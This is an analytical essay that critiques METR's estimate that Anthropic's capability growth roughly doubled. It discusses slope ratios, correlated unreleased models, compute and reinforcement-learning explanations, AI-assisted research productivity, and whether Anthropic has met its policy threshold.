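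The second reading favors 1.9, because the other developers' inflated scores would distort the scale on which the analyst places Claude. But a constant difference in tuning would not change the growth rates, so the difference must have grown or shrunk over time, or affected some generations of tests more than others.

In the public ECI, which already includes every developer, nostalgebraist finds a roughly twofold break for Anthropic. This supports the figure of 1.9, but it is based on few models and on benchmarks that developers may also have tuned for.

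The figure of 1.4 is an alternative estimate from different data. It does not mean that only 40% of the acceleration was real, or that the other developers had sped up by 40%. It is well below the policy's threshold. It is also slightly below the lower end of METR's own interval, so the choice of data creates uncertainty that the interval does not include.

### How many new models are there?

The unreleased models provide less independent evidence than you might expect from their number. Two of them, Model 2 and a version called Model 3 Early, share dates with public models, and their scores differ from those of their public counterparts by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of growth at the new pace.

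If the two models in each pair share a base model, as dprkay assumes, each pair should count as little more than one independent model (1.1 if the errors of related models have a correlation of 0.8). Model 3 Early is presumably also related to Model 3. The added models, which raised the ratio from 1.7 to 1.9, may therefore amount to only two or three independent models.

An error shared by all the newest models could moderately distort the estimate. If it made them score 2 points too high, the true gain over the year would be 27 points instead of 29, and the ratio would be about 1.8. An error of 6 points would lower the ratio to 1.5, but nobody has given a reason to expect one that large.

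The newer models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a one-off jump at Mythos Preview. dprkay accepts this but still expects that there was a jump too, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7.

Allowing for a jump brought dprkay's slope ratio down to 1.63, or 1.69 with the new slope starting ten weeks later. The main difference from METR's estimate must be in the baseline rather than in current growth, because the later line still rises by 27 to 29 points a year. Dividing those rates by dprkay's ratios gives an earlier slope of 16 to 18 points a year, compared with METR's 15.

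The likely reason is that dprkay's earlier line runs up to Mythos Preview, so it includes months that METR counts as part of the faster period. dprkay also left out the Sonnet models, Anthropic's middle tier. The two analyses would give similar forecasts for next year's best model, even though one ratio is close to the policy's threshold and the other is well short of it. For anyone planning for the next model, the growth rate of 27 to 29 is more useful than either ratio.

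dprkay's line without the Mythos models rises at about 2.3 times METR's implied baseline, but much of this may be the smaller models catching up. In April, relative to the old trend, Opus 4.7 was 4.8 points behind Mythos Preview. Growing about 7 points a year faster than the Mythos line, the Opus models would close that gap in a little over eight months, and the extra growth would then stop.

But dprkay thinks this explains only part of the rise, since Opus 5.5 and Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line. If the smaller models catch up with larger ones that are improving at 27 points a year or more, the company has improved faster than before. The refit without Mythos is therefore good evidence that one large model did not create the whole acceleration, but it gives little support for a ratio as high as 2.3.

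### What the compute evidence rules out

METR found that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. This could mean that training compute kept growing at its old rate across successive models, even if some models used more or less than expected for their date.

dprkay uses this distinction to explain the puzzle of April. Suppose Mythos Preview was on the usual compute trend and Opus 4.7 was well below it. Mythos Preview would then have scored above the old trend because of better methods, while Opus 4.7 had the same methods but less compute, and ended up close to the trend. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 7 to 11 points, as in Meta's Llama families, Mythos Preview would have needed about three to five times the compute of Opus 4.7 to score 4.8 points more.

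The same two scores would also fit a different account, in which Mythos Preview was an unusually large model and Opus 4.7 was a normal one. Methods would then have improved at the usual pace until April and faster later. METR has seen the compute figures, and its finding makes the first account more likely, but outsiders can't tell how much compute Mythos Preview used.

Anthropic could also have changed how it used its training compute while the total grew steadily. Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning may make scores rise faster on tasks with checkable answers, even if the total stays the same. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes too large a share for Anthropic to double it again. If such a shift drove much of the capability growth, the benefit should fade. nostalgebraist suggests a version of this explanation, in which Anthropic's break was OpenAI's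 earlier one arriving late.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration applies only to October 2026. Other causes probably mattered more a year earlier, so AI's share for the whole year should be lower. If its share had risen steadily from 20% to 80%, for instance, AI would account for half of the roughly 14 extra points that Anthropic gained over the year.

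Model 4 finished training between September and October 2026, so it could not have helped produce gains made in the spring. Even if researchers use a model from its first day, it affects their results only after they have learned to use it well and trained something new with its help. dprkay guesses that the effect on pretraining takes three to six months. A break in October 2025 would therefore need help from AI models available by the middle of that year.

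METR found that Anthropic's staff believed AI was helping them a great deal. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

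METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra shows that a twelvefold gain in personal productivity need not conflict with a twofold gain in progress. Growth in capability comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If each normally supplies half the growth and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Better methods depend on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. If these matter equally and experiment compute has not sped up, researchers must get nine times as much done to make methods improve three times as fast.

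Cotra estimates that the necessary gain is four- to ninefold, then raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Tenfold is close to what the staff reported.

Running the calculation in the other direction makes the agreement less impressive, because the result depends on the weights given to work and experiment compute. With equal weights, a twelvefold gain in work speeds up methods about 3.5-fold and total growth 2.2-fold. Total growth speeds up 1.6-fold if researchers' work has only a third of the weight, and 3.1-fold if it has two-thirds. Nobody knows the weights well enough to choose between these, so the polls are compatible with METR's estimate but also with a ratio of 1.6 or 3.

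80,000 Hours argues that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. This is reasonable for a single breakthrough, whose benefits should run out, but less convincing for hiring, because a company can sustain a faster pace of hiring. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers at Anthropic grows by half or more each year.

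I think METR's evidence makes AI a likely major cause, but the 80% figure is the least secure number in its assessment. It comes from judgment about evidence the public can't see, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. The measured acceleration doesn't depend on this figure, so the slope ratio would still be 1.9 even if AI explained only a third of the extra growth.

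### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Cotra thinks Anthropic has met the threshold. Measured growth is about twice its former rate, AI is a plausible cause, and METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic was more cautious. According to Cotra, it wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Part of the disagreement may be over what AI has to cause. On METR's figures, Anthropic's models now gain 29 points a year, up from 15, and AI accounts for about 11 of the extra 14. Without AI's help, they would gain about 18. Growth is therefore 1.9 times its past rate, but only 1.6 times what it would be without AI. For AI alone to add 15 points a year, as much as the entire old rate, while other causes still supplied a fifth of the increase, growth would have to reach 2.25 times its past rate.

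Cotra's summary of the policy does not seem to require that much. Under it, the threshold is met if Anthropic has observed or expects a doubling of overall progress and AI is a plausible cause. On that wording, a ratio of 1.9 that appears to be rising is hard to distinguish from one that has reached the threshold. The main doubt is whether 1.9 is right, given the estimate of 1.4 with other developers included and the range of 1.1 to 2.9.

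Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to METR's report the day it was published. McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions, including that AI was speeding up the research, but said it was hard to tell by how much (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

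McCandlish also promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands relative to its policy. That analysis could resolve several of these questions without revealing any research methods if it included the slope ratio with each family of related models counted once, old models' scores on Anthropic's newest tests, and Mythos Preview's compute as a multiple of Opus 4.7's.
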